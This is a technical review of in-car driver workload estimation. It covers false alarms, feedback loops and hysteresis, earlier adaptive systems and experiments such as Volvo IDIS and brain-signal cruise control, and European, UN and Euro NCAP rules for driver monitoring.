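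These figures count drivers rather than warnings, so they don't give a positive predictive value. Drivers are also imperfect judges of their own state. One driver in the Toronto simulator was falling asleep after 40 minutes but gave a rating that meant "alert". Of the drivers who felt they had received a false distraction warning, 37% had been adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls, which is what the system should detect.

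Drivers could find workload warnings harder to accept than warnings about looking away from the road. A driver who gets a "keep eyes on road" message can usually remember looking away, but has nothing to check a high-workload warning against, and may dismiss a correct one as easily as a false one.

Most Subaru owners surveyed put up with the errors. Although 44% found the alerts annoying, 70% wanted the system again. Only 4% of those with a driver profile had switched the system off in their profile, mainly because the alerts were too frequent or annoying. However, only 1.7% of the owners invited completed the survey, and more than two-thirds of the sample were over 60.

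Other surveys found more people switching systems off. The British consumer group Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners in January 2025 and found that 32% had turned off attention or drowsiness monitoring, and 54% turned off at least one of five assistance features at least some of the time. The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* reports that one in five Australian motorists whose cars have such features switch them off. *Your attention please*, a 2025 test of six new cars, notes that the law requires driver monitors to switch back on at every start, which makes the bad ones even more irritating.

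Manufacturers can reduce false alarms by making a system less sensitive, as Mitsubishi did with the driver monitor in its Triton pickup in 2024, according to CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows*. But a less sensitive system also misses more real cases. An engineer at Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for insurers, describes the same conflict for driver assistance in general, saying that a car that intervenes sooner is more insurable but more annoying to drive. The problem persists, and McNamara (2026), in *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped*, reported in November that Euro NCAP's Matthew Avery had promised to make driver assistance better.

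False alarms don't necessarily cancel out a system's benefits. NRMA's *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025) summarises a randomised trial with Australian fleet drivers, in which alarms from Seeing Machines' Guardian system were associated with 55% fewer fatigue events and 48% less hard braking. Truck operators told the Australian regulator NHVR that the safety benefits of such devices far outweighed the trouble with false alerts. But professional drivers have employers who may see the alerts and tell them to keep the system on. Private drivers don't have this oversight, and workload classifiers are not yet trusted as much as these fatigue alarms.

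### Misses that nobody notices

Drivers notice false alarms, but they can easily overlook a warning that never came. Only 9% of the Subaru owners thought the system had ever failed to alert them when it could have. Yet in track tests that NRMA describes, Subaru's system detected only about 10% of severe impairment events, such as near-crashes, by fatigued drivers. The two results aren't directly comparable because the survey question also covered distraction, but owners' impressions are still a poor guide to how much a system misses.

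That makes over-reliance hard to correct. *Cyclist at 12 o'clock!*, a 2024 review of driver assistance, describes drivers who come to expect the technology to detect every hazard and so pay less attention to the road. A workload estimate might give false reassurance in a subtler way. If the woman knows her car holds back calls when she is busy, she may treat every call that gets through as a sign it is safe to talk. But at 85% sensitivity, the car would still label about one of her six high-load windows each hour as "not high".

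### When the response changes the signals

An intervention also changes the state the car is measuring. *Do driver monitoring technologies improve the driving behaviour of distracted drivers?* (Bassani, Catani and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 42 people in a motorway simulator. A third only drove, a third also did sums on a tablet, and a third did the sums in a car with a commercial distraction warning device. The device beeped when drivers looked down, and after three seconds a voice told them to look ahead. The researchers had told these drivers to carry on with the sums despite the warnings.

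The warnings improved lane keeping slightly at best. The standard deviation of lane position was about 22 cm for undistracted drivers, 34 to 42 cm for distracted drivers without the device, and 32 to 33 cm for distracted drivers with it. The difference between the two distracted groups could easily have been due to chance. Distracted men with the device drove about 22 km/h faster than distracted men without it. Distracted drivers often slow down to compensate, so the device may have made these men feel safe enough not to, though each group had only nine men.

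Drivers also took reaction tests before and after the drive. Undistracted drivers reacted about as quickly afterwards. Distracted drivers without the device were significantly slower to respond to sounds, and those with it were slower to respond to both sounds and images. Bassani and colleagues conclude that dealing with the device raised mental workload. This is plausible, but they only compared each group's results before and after the drive. They didn't test whether distracted drivers with the device slowed down more than those without it, and they didn't measure workload during the drive.

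If a warning raises workload, a car that warns about high workload could get stuck in a loop. Suppose it warns when the driver's heart rate is 1.5 standard deviations above normal for that driver. The driver is at 1.2 when a bump in the road briefly pushes the reading to 1.6, and the car gives a warning. The warning startles the driver, which adds 0.5 to the original 1.2 for the next half minute. The reading is now 1.7, so the car warns again.

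Holding back messages can make the car switch repeatedly between holding and delivering them. Suppose the road takes up 60% of a driver's capacity, messages add 15 percentage points, and the car holds messages when the total exceeds 70%. With messages, the total is 75%, so the car holds them. The total then drops to 60%, so the car delivers them all, which raises it to 75% again. This cycle would continue for as long as the road stayed the same.

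Interventions also make a system's records hard to interpret. If the car holds a call and the driver then gets through a junction calmly, the records can't show whether holding the call helped or the driver was never busy. A manufacturer that retrained its model on such records might train it to treat successful interventions as false alarms. One remedy is to skip harmless interventions, such as delaying a routine notice, on a small random share of occasions and compare the results, but nobody could justify skipping a safety-critical warning this way.

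### Limiting the damage

The best protection against errors is to choose actions that the driver or the car can easily undo. If the car holds back a message, it can deliver it after, say, two minutes, or as soon as the driver presses a button. If the car leaves a longer gap to the vehicle in front, the driver can close it with the accelerator. Returning control of the car to the driver is harder, because it requires another takeover request, which adds to the driver's workload.

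Less intrusive responses also reduce C_FP, so the car can reasonably act on weaker evidence. Lane departure warnings are an encouraging precedent. Kelley Blue Book reports that an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of 2,400 vehicles found the warnings switched on in 87% of cars, up from 51% eight years earlier. It credits carmakers with making the systems less obtrusive.

Hysteresis, which means using a higher threshold to start an action than to stop it, prevents the rapid switching in the message example. The car could hold messages when the load rises above 70% and release them only when it falls below 50%. If holding them lowers the load from 75% to 60%, the car keeps holding until the road gets easier. The gap between the thresholds, here 20 points, has to be larger than the effect of the action, here 15 points. With thresholds of 70% and 65%, the car would still switch back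 and forth. A wider gap makes the car slower to stop a mistaken action, so hysteresis suits held messages much better than takeovers. It also doesn't help with the warning loop, where the action raises the reading. There the car needs a pause after each warning, during which it ignores the signals the warning disturbed.

The car can also fall back on its standard behaviour when the evidence is weak. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers sensitivity from 85% to 50% and raises specificity from 85% to 98%. If load is high in 5% of windows, the car would catch 3 of the 6 high-load windows each hour instead of 5, but it would make about 2 false detections instead of 17, and 57% of its detections would be correct. That is still far too low for a takeover, but it may be acceptable for a mild change, such as an earlier collision warning.

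Abstaining makes most sense when the model can't distinguish overload from drowsiness, since the wrong choice would make things worse. The car can often wait for more evidence, because a merge is over in 20 seconds, whereas drivers in the Toronto simulator spent an average of 29 minutes moderately drowsy. If the driver's eyes close for a second or two, the car should sound the alarm at once, but it can do that by tracking the eyelids alone, regardless of the workload classifier's output.

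## What has happened when vehicles adapted to estimated workload?

Carmakers have held back messages from busy drivers since at least 1997. The early systems judged how demanding the driving was from the indicators, pedals and steering, and did not measure the driver. In later experiments, cars responded to live workload estimates from drivers' brain signals. In one, drivers' average reaction time improved, mainly because the car stopped testing them when they were likely to be slow. In another, drivers disliked a cruise control that used the estimates. Neither experiment compared the estimate with a simple rule based on the road ahead.

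### Cars that held back calls

The first Saab 9-5, launched in 1997, had what the company called a dynamic workload manager. According to SaabPlanet, it briefly suppressed dashboard messages or intercepted a phone call when the driver used the indicators or braked hard. The Dialogue Manager from General Motors and Saab also used information about speed and the windscreen wipers. A General Motors engineer told Work Truck that if someone was driving on a winding road in heavy rain, for example, it might be better to delay a low-fuel message until they were off that road.

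Volvo introduced its Intelligent Driver Information System (IDIS) in 2003. According to a 2004 Volvo Cars press release, the system monitored acceleration, braking, steering angle, the indicators, reverse gear and the driver's use of the infotainment controls. When a signal passed its threshold, IDIS held back calls, texts and routine car messages. It kept holding them for a short time after each such event, because a demanding stretch often consists of several events with small gaps between them. A driver who braked for a roundabout, turned into it and then indicated to leave would therefore get one continuous quiet period instead of three separate ones.

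IDIS could hold a call for up to five seconds. After that, the caller got a busy signal or voicemail, and the driver saw a missed-call message once the driving became easier. Urgent safety messages always came through, and the driver could switch the system off.

Volvo's IDIS used only data from the car to estimate what Volvo called the driver's "calculated workload level". *Towards next generation intelligent driver information system* more accurately describes the first version as monitoring the demands of the driving situation. IDIS could hold back a phone call during a merge, but it could not detect when a driver on a straight road was deep in thought.

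Ford also planned to measure the driver. Its diagram of a *Driver Workload Estimator* lists heart rate, breathing, temperature, speed, steering and traffic density as inputs to an algorithm that determines when to turn on a Do Not Disturb function. The diagram does not show how much the body signals would have added to the estimate.

### AIDE and SAVE-IT

Two large research programmes in the 2000s tried to extend this idea to everything in the car that might interrupt the driver. The European Union funded one of them, AIDE, which involved Volvo, BMW, Fiat, PSA Peugeot Citroën, Bosch and others. In *Meeting the Challenges of Future Automotive HMI Design*, Engström, Arfwidsson and colleagues describe its general aim as integrating driver assistance and information systems safely and efficiently. The design combined data on the driver, the vehicle and the surroundings so, unlike IDIS, it was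 meant to take account of the driver's state.

The *Review of European Human Factors Research on Adaptive Interface Technologies for Automobiles*, from the American SAVE-IT programme, lists ways a car could adapt, including locking out some information, presenting information more slowly, holding messages until driving is easier and changing the thresholds for collision warnings.

*Task acceptability and workload driving city streets rural roads and expressways* (2007), a SAVE-IT study, proposed a workload manager that would estimate workload from road and traffic conditions, using live traffic data, look-up tables or both. Adaptive cruise control radar supplied the distance to the car ahead and the number of vehicles nearby. The tables came from people's ratings of clips of road scenes, with adjustments for features such as roadworks, lane drops, curves and hills.

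A table like this gives every driver the same score for the same scene, so it is cheap and predictable and needs no calibration to the driver. But drivers in the Jaguar Land Rover study differed widely in how demanding they found the same route, so a single score would often be wrong for individuals.

### Two tests of road-based rules

*Reducing drivers' mental workload by means of an adaptive man-machine interface* (Piechulla, Mayser and colleagues, 2003) describes a working car that estimated the driver's workload and, whenever the estimate passed a threshold, sent incoming calls to the driver's mailbox without notifying the driver. The car based its estimate on the coming traffic situation, which it looked up in an on-board map database, then refined it with sensors that monitored the traffic and the car's own movements.

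The researchers tested the car in a field experiment, using both objective measures and drivers' ratings of workload, and called the results promising. Removing phone calls very likely reduced workload. It is harder to tell whether the car removed the right calls, because drivers cannot judge calls they never hear about. Volvo's missed-call message at least let drivers notice mistakes.

A more recent test was less successful. Meiser, Alles and colleagues (2022), in *In-Vehicle Interface Adaptation to Environment-Induced Cognitive Workload*, had 35 people drive a simulator through countryside and then a city while doing tasks on a screen, such as calling a contact or searching for a playlist. For 16 of them, the screen switched to a simpler layout when they entered the city, while the other 19 kept the full layout. Both layouts had the buttons needed for the tasks on the first page.

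The simpler layout didn't help. Drivers with the unchanging screen needed fewer clicks in the city than in the countryside, but those whose screen changed did not improve. The two groups rated their screens about equally. Meiser and colleagues suggest that the change itself may have confused drivers.

The experiment was a weak test of adaptation, though, because driving in the city did not raise workload. When drivers had no screen task, their heart rates were slightly lower in the city, probably because everyone drove the countryside first and had got used to the simulator. Drivers with the unchanging screen also had more recent experience, averaging 10,639 km in the past year compared with 2,733 km for those with the adaptive screen. The study does show that changing a familiar screen can have drawbacks, which the benefits of adapting would have to outweigh even if the workload estimate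 were always right.

### Brain signals on a German highway

*Improving Human Performance in a Real Operating Environment through Real-Time Mental Workload* (Kohlmorgen, Dornhege and colleagues, 2007) describes a road trial by a team that included DaimlerChrysler. Seventeen people drove at about 100 km/h in ordinary daytime traffic on the B10 near Stuttgart, each wearing 32 electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity.

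Every 7.5 seconds, a voice said "left" or "right" in German, and the driver pressed a button on the matching index finger. This task stood in for dealing with the car's warnings and messages. In alternate two-minute blocks, the drivers also did a demanding mental task. One version was silently counting down in steps of 27 from a number between 800 and 999. The other was following a man reading from a book while a woman read the news at the same time.

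The researchers trained a separate detector for each driver and each task on a first session, then used it live in a second session about half an hour later. The detector measured the strength of selected brain rhythms over the last 10 to 30 seconds and updated its estimate five times a second, with hysteresis to stop its output from switching back and forth. Before training, the researchers removed any electrode whose signal seemed to reflect muscle or eye movements that differed between the easy and hard blocks, so that the detector could not use those movements to tell the blocks apart.

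In the second session, accuracy passed 70% for 11 of the 17 drivers on the counting task and for 8 on the listening task. Guessing would give 50%. One driver's detector was right more than 90% of the time on both tasks. These figures leave out the start of each block, typically the first 10 seconds, when the detector could not yet have responded. This is still a better test than most because the detector was tested on a new recording, although that recording came from the same driver on the same day, doing the same kind of task.

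For the last 11 drivers, the car stopped giving the left-right prompts whenever the detector indicated high workload. Average reaction times were significantly better than in the first session, and they got worse only for drivers whose detectors performed poorly.

Kohlmorgen and colleagues acknowledge that reaction times improved mainly because the car stopped measuring them under load, when people react more slowly. Suppose a driver takes 900 milliseconds to respond in easy blocks and 1,100 in hard ones. With equal numbers of prompts in both, the average is 1,000. If the car drops every prompt in the hard blocks, the average falls to 900, a 10% improvement, even though the driver has not become any faster.

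The researchers convert a gain of 100 milliseconds into 2.8 metres of braking distance at 100 km/h, which is unjustified because delaying messages until the driver is less busy doesn't help a busy driver react faster to a child running into the road. The driver in the example would still take 1,100 milliseconds to respond under load. Practice may also have contributed to the gain, since the session with the detector always came second.

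The trial shows that a car can estimate workload from brain signals in traffic and act on the estimate, at least for some drivers. The result is relevant to delivering messages when people can deal with them quickly, because the suppressed prompts were the ones that would have got slow answers. The trial isn't evidence that the system made anyone a safer driver.

### A display that appeared when drivers swerved

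*Monitoring driver's mental workload for user adaptive aid* (Dijksterhuis, 2014) describes an experiment that compared adaptive help with help that was always on. About 30 people drove a simulator on winding country roads while the simulator held their speed at 80 km/h. A head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, could show the car's position in its lane. The display was off on some stretches and always on during others. On the rest, it came on only when the driver's lane keeping had been poor over the last 30 seconds.

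Any of three things triggered the adaptive version:

- the car spent more than 25% of the time within 12.5 cm of a lane edge
- it spent more than 10% of the time over an edge
- the standard deviation of its lane position exceeded 22 cm

The display turned off when all three values had fallen below their limits, with a delay of at least 10 seconds to prevent flicker. The researchers had chosen the limits in a pilot study with eight people, most of whom agreed that their steering had got worse before the display came on.

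Drivers swerved slightly less with the adaptive display than with no display, by about 2 cm in the standard deviation of lane position. They also spent 3 percentage points less time over the lane edges than with the permanent display. The permanent display was not significantly better than none. Drivers rated the adaptive version as more useful and more satisfying than the permanent one, though both scored lower after the drive than people had expected. The displays did not significantly change the mental effort drivers reported.

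Timing evidently mattered here, but perhaps because the display's appearance worked as an alarm, which a display that is always on can't do. In the questionnaire afterwards, 39% of drivers said they had mostly ignored the display. Of the rest, 79% had used its appearance as a warning to steer better, and only 16% had used its position information.

The trigger was also a rule based on lane keeping, and it used no driver sensor or trained model. It would be a poor substitute for a workload estimate because mental load tends to make steering steadier on a calm road, so a driver absorbed in a phone call might never set it off.

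### A cruise control that followed brain signals

In a later experiment, Dijksterhuis used a learned estimate of workload to control the car's speed. Eighteen people first drove a simulator at a speed they found comfortable, which averaged 95 km/h. They then did three short rides at 75%, 100% and 125% of that speed while an electrode cap recorded their brain activity. A classifier learned to label the three rides as low, comfortable and high workload.

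In the rides that followed, a "high" verdict made the car slow by 25%, and a "low" verdict made it speed up by 25%. The car then kept its new speed for at least 20 seconds unless there was a collision. Before acting, the software smoothed the classifier's probabilities ten times a second:

new value = 0.01 × latest probability + 0.99 × previous value

After a sudden change, this takes about 7 seconds to move halfway to the new level. Regardless of the brain signals, a separate safety rule slowed the car if any part of it had been outside the lane for more than 40% of the previous 20 seconds.

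On the calibration rides, the version using high-frequency signals was 90% accurate at telling the three levels apart, and the version using lower frequencies was 68% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. But these scores came from leaving out one second of data at a time, with the seconds on either side still in the training set. The high frequencies also contain a lot of muscle activity.

The live system behaved erratically. Over 6 hours and 42 minutes of driving, it changed the speed 726 times, or about once every 33 seconds. The car spent about a third of that time below 40 km/h, where the software allowed no further slowing. Three "high" workload estimates were enough to slow a car from 90 km/h to 68, then 51, then 38. Slowing down should have lowered workload and brought the speed back up, but in some rides the estimate stayed "high" and the car stayed slow. In others the estimate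 stayed "low", so the car accelerated until the driver swerved and the safety rule slowed it down, and then the cycle began again.

Drivers found these rides more effortful and less comfortable than rides in which brain signals had no influence on the speed. They also felt less able to control the car safely and thought its speed was less like the one they would have chosen. Neither version of the classifier did better than the other on any of these ratings, although their accuracy had differed by 22 points during calibration.

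Dijksterhuis gives several possible reasons for the failure. Brain signals drift over a session, and the live rides included speeds far outside the range used for training. In one session, an electrode became noisy just before the last calibration ride. The classifier learned to associate the noise with that ride's label and then tended to output "high" for the rest of the session. A technical fault also delayed some classifications, mostly by less than a second but occasionally by about five. These delays probably mattered little because the system waited 20 seconds between changes.

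The experiment varied the length of the curves to make some rides harder, but drivers rated the rides as equally effortful, so the car had little change in workload to respond to. Even a perfect classifier could not have shown much benefit under these conditions. Drivers also could not switch the system off, which may have lowered their ratings of it. The clearest lesson is that a high score on calibration data did not predict a usable system. Dijksterhuis suggests using such estimates for information or advice first, and speculates that drivers would tolerate more errors from a system that did not control the car directly.

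### Adapting takeover requests

*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator studies of drivers taking over from automated driving. In one, 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. In the other, 29 people saw the request to take over either on a head-up display or on a tablet beside the steering wheel. The drivers had been typing or searching for something on a screen, and the researchers recorded their gaze and brain activity.

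The researchers set the timing and location in advance, so the car did not respond to the driver's state. They used the results to propose rules for a future system. For example, a car might give drivers more time and use the head-up display when the surroundings are complex and there is no immediate hazard, but give them less time and use the lower display for a hazard in simple surroundings.

A car could follow most of these rules without a workload classifier, because it already measures its speed and the surrounding traffic and can detect whether the driver is using its built-in screen. The shorter times would also conflict with the ten-second minimum in the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping.

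In their 2026 study of silent automation failures, Wang and colleagues also recorded drivers' brain activity without acting on it. They used the recordings to help explain how drivers responded. Each driver saw the same type of display throughout, which showed what the car had detected, its planned path, both or neither. Experiments like this can suggest when a driver needs help, but a live system would also have to recognise that moment soon enough to help and choose the right response.

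### What would a driver estimate add to a simple rule?

To show that measuring the driver is worthwhile, an experiment has to compare help based on that measurement with simpler approaches, such as help given all the time, at random or according to a map. Showing that it is better than no help isn't enough, because the simpler approaches might do just as well. The table shows which comparisons each experiment made.

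| Experiment | What triggered the change | No adaptation | Help always on | Randomly timed help | Rule based on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohlmorgen and colleagues | Learned estimate from brain signals | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dijksterhuis, lane display | Poor lane keeping | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dijksterhuis, cruise control | Learned estimate from brain signals, plus poor lane keeping | Yes | No | No | No |
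| Meiser and colleagues | Entering the city | Yes | No | No | This was the rule |

The best evidence that a learned estimate of workload can improve the timing of help comes from outside cars. Dijksterhuis cites a 2007 study by Wilson and Russell in which people controlled simulated drones while a neural network estimated their workload from brain, eye and heart signals. They performed better when help followed these estimates than when it came at random. He also cites a study in which people regulated cabin air in a simulation, and help triggered by body signals worked better than help triggered by a system error. Drivers have less to gain from such help, because most handle ordinary roads without it, whereas these tasks are complex and usually need a lot of training.

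A rule based on the road can act before workload rises, which no driver sensor can do. If a car travelling at 50 km/h starts holding messages 200 metres before a junction, the driver gets 14 seconds without them before reaching it. The classifier in the earlier example would respond 21 to 24 seconds after the load began. But a map can't show that the woman is still worrying about her parents' house ten minutes after her brother has hung up. Gaze might reveal some of this, and Euro NCAP already rewards cars that adapt to where the driver is looking, but she may be looking straight ahead while she worries.

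Adding a classifier to catch what the rule misses can do more harm than good. Take the earlier example of 120 windows an hour, 6 of them with high load, and a classifier with 85% sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the rule holds messages in 20 windows, including 4 of the 6. In the other 100, the classifier would catch about 1.7 of the 2 remaining high-load windows and wrongly flag about 15 others, so only about 10% of its flags would be correct. If a needless delay does 1 unit of harm and a message at a busy moment does 4, as before, adding the classifier would do about 15 units of harm to prevent about 7.

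The classifier might be more useful for relaxing the rule. In the same example, the rule holds messages needlessly in 16 windows. If the car delivered them whenever the classifier's output was "not high", it would avoid nearly 14 of those delays but interrupt the driver at a busy moment about 0.6 times an hour, causing 2.4 units of harm. Because the estimate lags, the car could also deliver a message just as a junction began. It would be safer for the car to learn over many trips which junctions a particular driver finds easy.

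An experiment could test this by giving some drivers the rule alone and others the rule plus the estimate. To check whether timing matters, a third group could get the same changes on a schedule copied from drivers in the second group, so that they got the same amount of help but at times unrelated to their own state. The researchers would have to measure driving throughout, including when the car was holding back messages, to avoid the problem in the highway trial.

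It would also need more drivers. If each person tries two versions, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

n = 7.84 / d²

where d is the average difference between the versions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across drivers. With 18 drivers, as in the cruise control experiment, d has to be about 0.66, which is a large effect to expect from better timing alone. Detecting a d of 0.3 would take about 87 drivers, and separate groups would need considerably more.

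## What must a manufacturer show before selling such a system?

The main European and United Nations rules require cars to monitor where drivers look, not their mental workload, and set no pass mark for a workload classifier. A manufacturer that wants its car to act on a workload estimate must therefore meet the gaze rules and make its own case that the extra function is safe.

### The European distraction rule

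Since 7 July 2026, every new car sold in the European Union has needed a system that warns distracted drivers, as Norman (2026) reported in *EU mandates driver distraction warning tech in cars*. Newly launched models had already needed one since July 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (European Commission, 2023) sets the requirements, which also cover vans, lorries and buses.

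The rule mostly concerns drivers looking down. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) define a zone that begins 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and excludes the windows and a 10-degree margin around them. The zone typically includes the driver's lap and the gear lever. If the driver's gaze stays in this zone, the car must warn the driver within 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and within 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. The warning must be visible and include a sound or a vibration.

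A driver who is deep in thought but looking through the windscreen never triggers this warning. Manufacturers may add warnings for cognitive distraction but are not required to. The European Commission limited the rule to long visual distraction partly because the technology on the market was immature. The Commission plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027 and lists cognitive distraction among the subjects they will cover. A workload classifier in development now could therefore have to meet a legal standard soon after its launch.

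The annexes require manufacturers to minimise false positives in real driving but set no maximum rate, and the official spot checks count only missed warnings. A test driver, normally without glasses, a hat or a beard, looks at up to 14 places in the cabin in two speed ranges. The car fails only if it misses a warning for one of these places and misses it again in two re-tests. Before each measurement, the system must have judged the driver attentive for at least 15 seconds. A car that warned constantly therefore could not pass, but one that gave several false alarms an hour could.

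The European Commission has stricter documentation requirements. The manufacturer must supply results from repeated tests with human drivers and describe those drivers. If it used a simulator, it must compare the simulator's input data with data from a real car and analyse whether the results are valid. That last requirement would be hard to meet for much of the published research on workload classifiers.

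### United Nations rules for Levels 2 and 3

For Level 2, UN Regulation No. 171 requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. In the original version, published on EUR-Lex, the car must respond on this schedule, at the latest, when a driver looks away at more than 10 km/h:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road |
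| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop |

Looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away, but thinking about something else does not.

Some of the regulation's more general requirements would apply to any Level 2 car that adapted to workload. The driver must be able to handle whatever the system does, allowing for reaction time, and must need no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag, to override its steering. When several messages compete, the system must put the urgent ones first, however busy the driver is.

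Countries have since amended the regulation to allow more automation, most recently in June 2026. Norway welcomed the improved driver monitoring in the latest changes but objected that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car could bring Level 2 too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

For Level 3, UN Regulation No. 157 requires the driver to be seated, belted and showing the signs of availability described earlier, but none of these conditions measures workload. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that in June the countries also adopted a broader regulation on automated driving. It covers buses and lorries as well as cars.

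The newest UN rule on distraction also relies on gaze. In March 2026, countries voted 35 to 0 for the rule, which is based on the European regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

### What Euro NCAP rewards

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but manufacturers design cars to score well in them. Its July 2026 protocol gives up to 30 points for driver engagement, of which 25 are for driver monitoring and 5 for the design of the controls.

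| State the car detects | Points | Main definition |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | 5 | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
| Short distraction | 5 | Looks away that add up to 10 seconds in 30 |
| Phone use | 5 | Repeated looks at a phone |
| Impairment | 4 | Drowsiness, or the effects of alcohol or drugs |
| Microsleep | 2 | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | 2 | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds |
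| Unresponsive driver | 2 | Eyes closed for at least 6 seconds, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a warning |

No points are available for detecting workload. A hands-free call doesn't count as phone use either, because Euro NCAP defines phone use by gaze.

The protocol does reward cars for adapting to the driver's state. Of the 25 monitoring points, 7.5 are for warnings and 17.5 are for changing how the car responds. The main change is that the collision warning or automatic braking must come at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted or impaired driver than for an attentive one. At 80 km/h, a car travels 4.4 metres in that time.

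The car must switch to the setting that makes it react earlier within one second of the driver looking away continuously. After a short glance away, it may return to its normal setting once the driver has looked at the road for a second. To check the timing, the laboratory drives towards a target with an attentive driver, repeats the test with a distracted one and compares when the car reacts. The protocol requires the car to change its setting when it approaches a stationary car, a stationary motorcycle or a slower car.

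Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) grades Level 2 systems separately and gives points for other adaptations. A car can earn points if it responds to a driver's microsleep with a warning and a longer gap to the vehicle ahead. It may also wait up to 4.5 seconds instead of 3 before warning about a long look away, but it must keep its manual-driving timing in at least one kind of critical situation, such as complex traffic. This change in timing depends on the demands of the road and requires no estimate of the driver's workload.

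The same protocol requires a Level 2 system to switch off within ten seconds if driver monitoring stops working. That would be too drastic if only the workload estimate failed, since the camera might still be tracking the driver's gaze.

### Detection rates and false alerts

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) gives only indicative figures for how well a system should perform. Manufacturers have to report their systems' true-positive rates, the shares of real cases that the systems detect, but don't have to reach a particular rate.

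| State | False alerts an hour | Share of real cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | 0.05 | 60 to 80% |
| Short distraction | 0.05 | 60% |
| Phone use | 0.05 | 60% |
| Drowsiness | 0.5 | 40% |
| Microsleep | 0.01 | 40% |
| Sleep | 0.005 | 40% |
| Unresponsive driver | 0.001 | 60% |

The suggested detection rates are modest, but the suggested false-alert rates are very low. A rate of 0.05 an hour means one false alert every 20 hours. The workload classifier in the earlier example, with 85% sensitivity and specificity, gave about 17 false reports an hour, about 340 times as many. To reach 0.05, it would need a specificity of 99.96%. Such a classifier is therefore very poorly suited to a workload alarm, but using it to make a small change in the timing of another warning might still be acceptable.

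Euro NCAP's road drives are a further check on false alerts. If they reveal serious problems with driver acceptance, Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw the points for the feature responsible. A manufacturer could therefore lose points for a gaze system that works well by adding an annoying workload warning to it.

### Pulse data and European law

A workload classifier may need more sensitive data than a gaze monitor does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data that reveals something about a person's health. Months of heart-rate recordings could reveal an irregular heartbeat or suggest that the driver takes beta blockers. To process such data, a company generally needs the person's explicit consent or another specific legal exception. The owner can't consent for a friend who borrows the car, and an employee in a company van may not feel free to refuse.

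The distraction rule's own privacy clause allows the system to use a camera but not to identify the driver, and the system may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to work. If a manufacturer built workload warnings into its distraction system, it could not use face recognition there to load a personal profile. This makes personalisation harder, and classifiers usually do much worse without it.

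The EU's AI Act classes many AI safety components as high-risk, but for cars it leaves most of the detailed duties to vehicle-approval law. Lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules.

The Act also regulates emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, and bans it in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. Its introductory text excludes physical states such as fatigue and gives the detection of tired drivers as an example, but it doesn't mention mental workload. A system that only estimates workload is arguably closer to fatigue detection. But if a manufacturer trained its model on answers to the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which includes a frustration scale, or advertised that the car could tell when drivers were stressed, regulators might reasonably treat the system as emotion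 recognition.

The safest design would process pulse readings and video inside the car and delete them within minutes. The car could still send the manufacturer counts, such as how often it changed a warning.

### The United States and China

The United States and China are outside the agreement under which countries apply these UN regulations. American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards without prior government approval, and those standards have not required a distraction warning like Europe's. A 2021 law ordered the regulator to require technology that detects impaired drivers, but the regulator missed the November 2024 deadline. An American manufacturer might therefore not have to defend its evidence for a workload system until something went wrong, in a recall or in court.

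China is writing its own standard for Level 2 systems while monitoring the UN standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In January 2026, its representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier UN rules before extending them. The task force's chair replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems.

China's 2021 rules on car data let companies collect biometric data, including faces, voices and heart rhythms, only to make driving safer and only when there is sufficient need. A manufacturer could probably justify using pulse data to time a collision warning, but not to choose music.

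### A safety case for an earlier warning

Suppose a manufacturer wants to give the collision warning 200 milliseconds earlier when the driver's workload has been high for some time. This would extend to workload what Euro NCAP already rewards for gaze. The car warns the driver when the time to collision falls below a threshold:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

If the car is closing at 15 metres per second and the threshold is 2.5 seconds, it warns the driver at 37.5 metres. Under high workload the threshold rises to 2.7 seconds, so the warning comes at 40.5 metres.

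The manufacturer would need a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The main claim might be that the earlier warning helps drivers under high workload and doesn't make any group of drivers less safe. Three international standards cover different ways this claim could be false.

**ISO 26262** covers faults in electronics and software, such as a workload estimate that freezes at "high". Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3, 3 being the hardest to control). If no rating is zero, the sum gives the safety level, from A at 7 to D at 10, and a lower sum requires only ordinary quality management. For example, a needless warning might make the driver brake hard in front of another car, and ratings of 2, 4 and 1 for that hazard would give 7, or level A. If the car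 took over the steering by mistake at motorway speed, the ratings could be 3, 4 and 3, giving level D, which requires far more rigorous development.

ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but still produce wrong results. For instance, a dark underpass might widen the driver's pupils and lead the classifier to report high workload. The manufacturer has to identify such triggers, test them and search for ones it hasn't thought of. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as drivers paying less attention because they expect an early warning.

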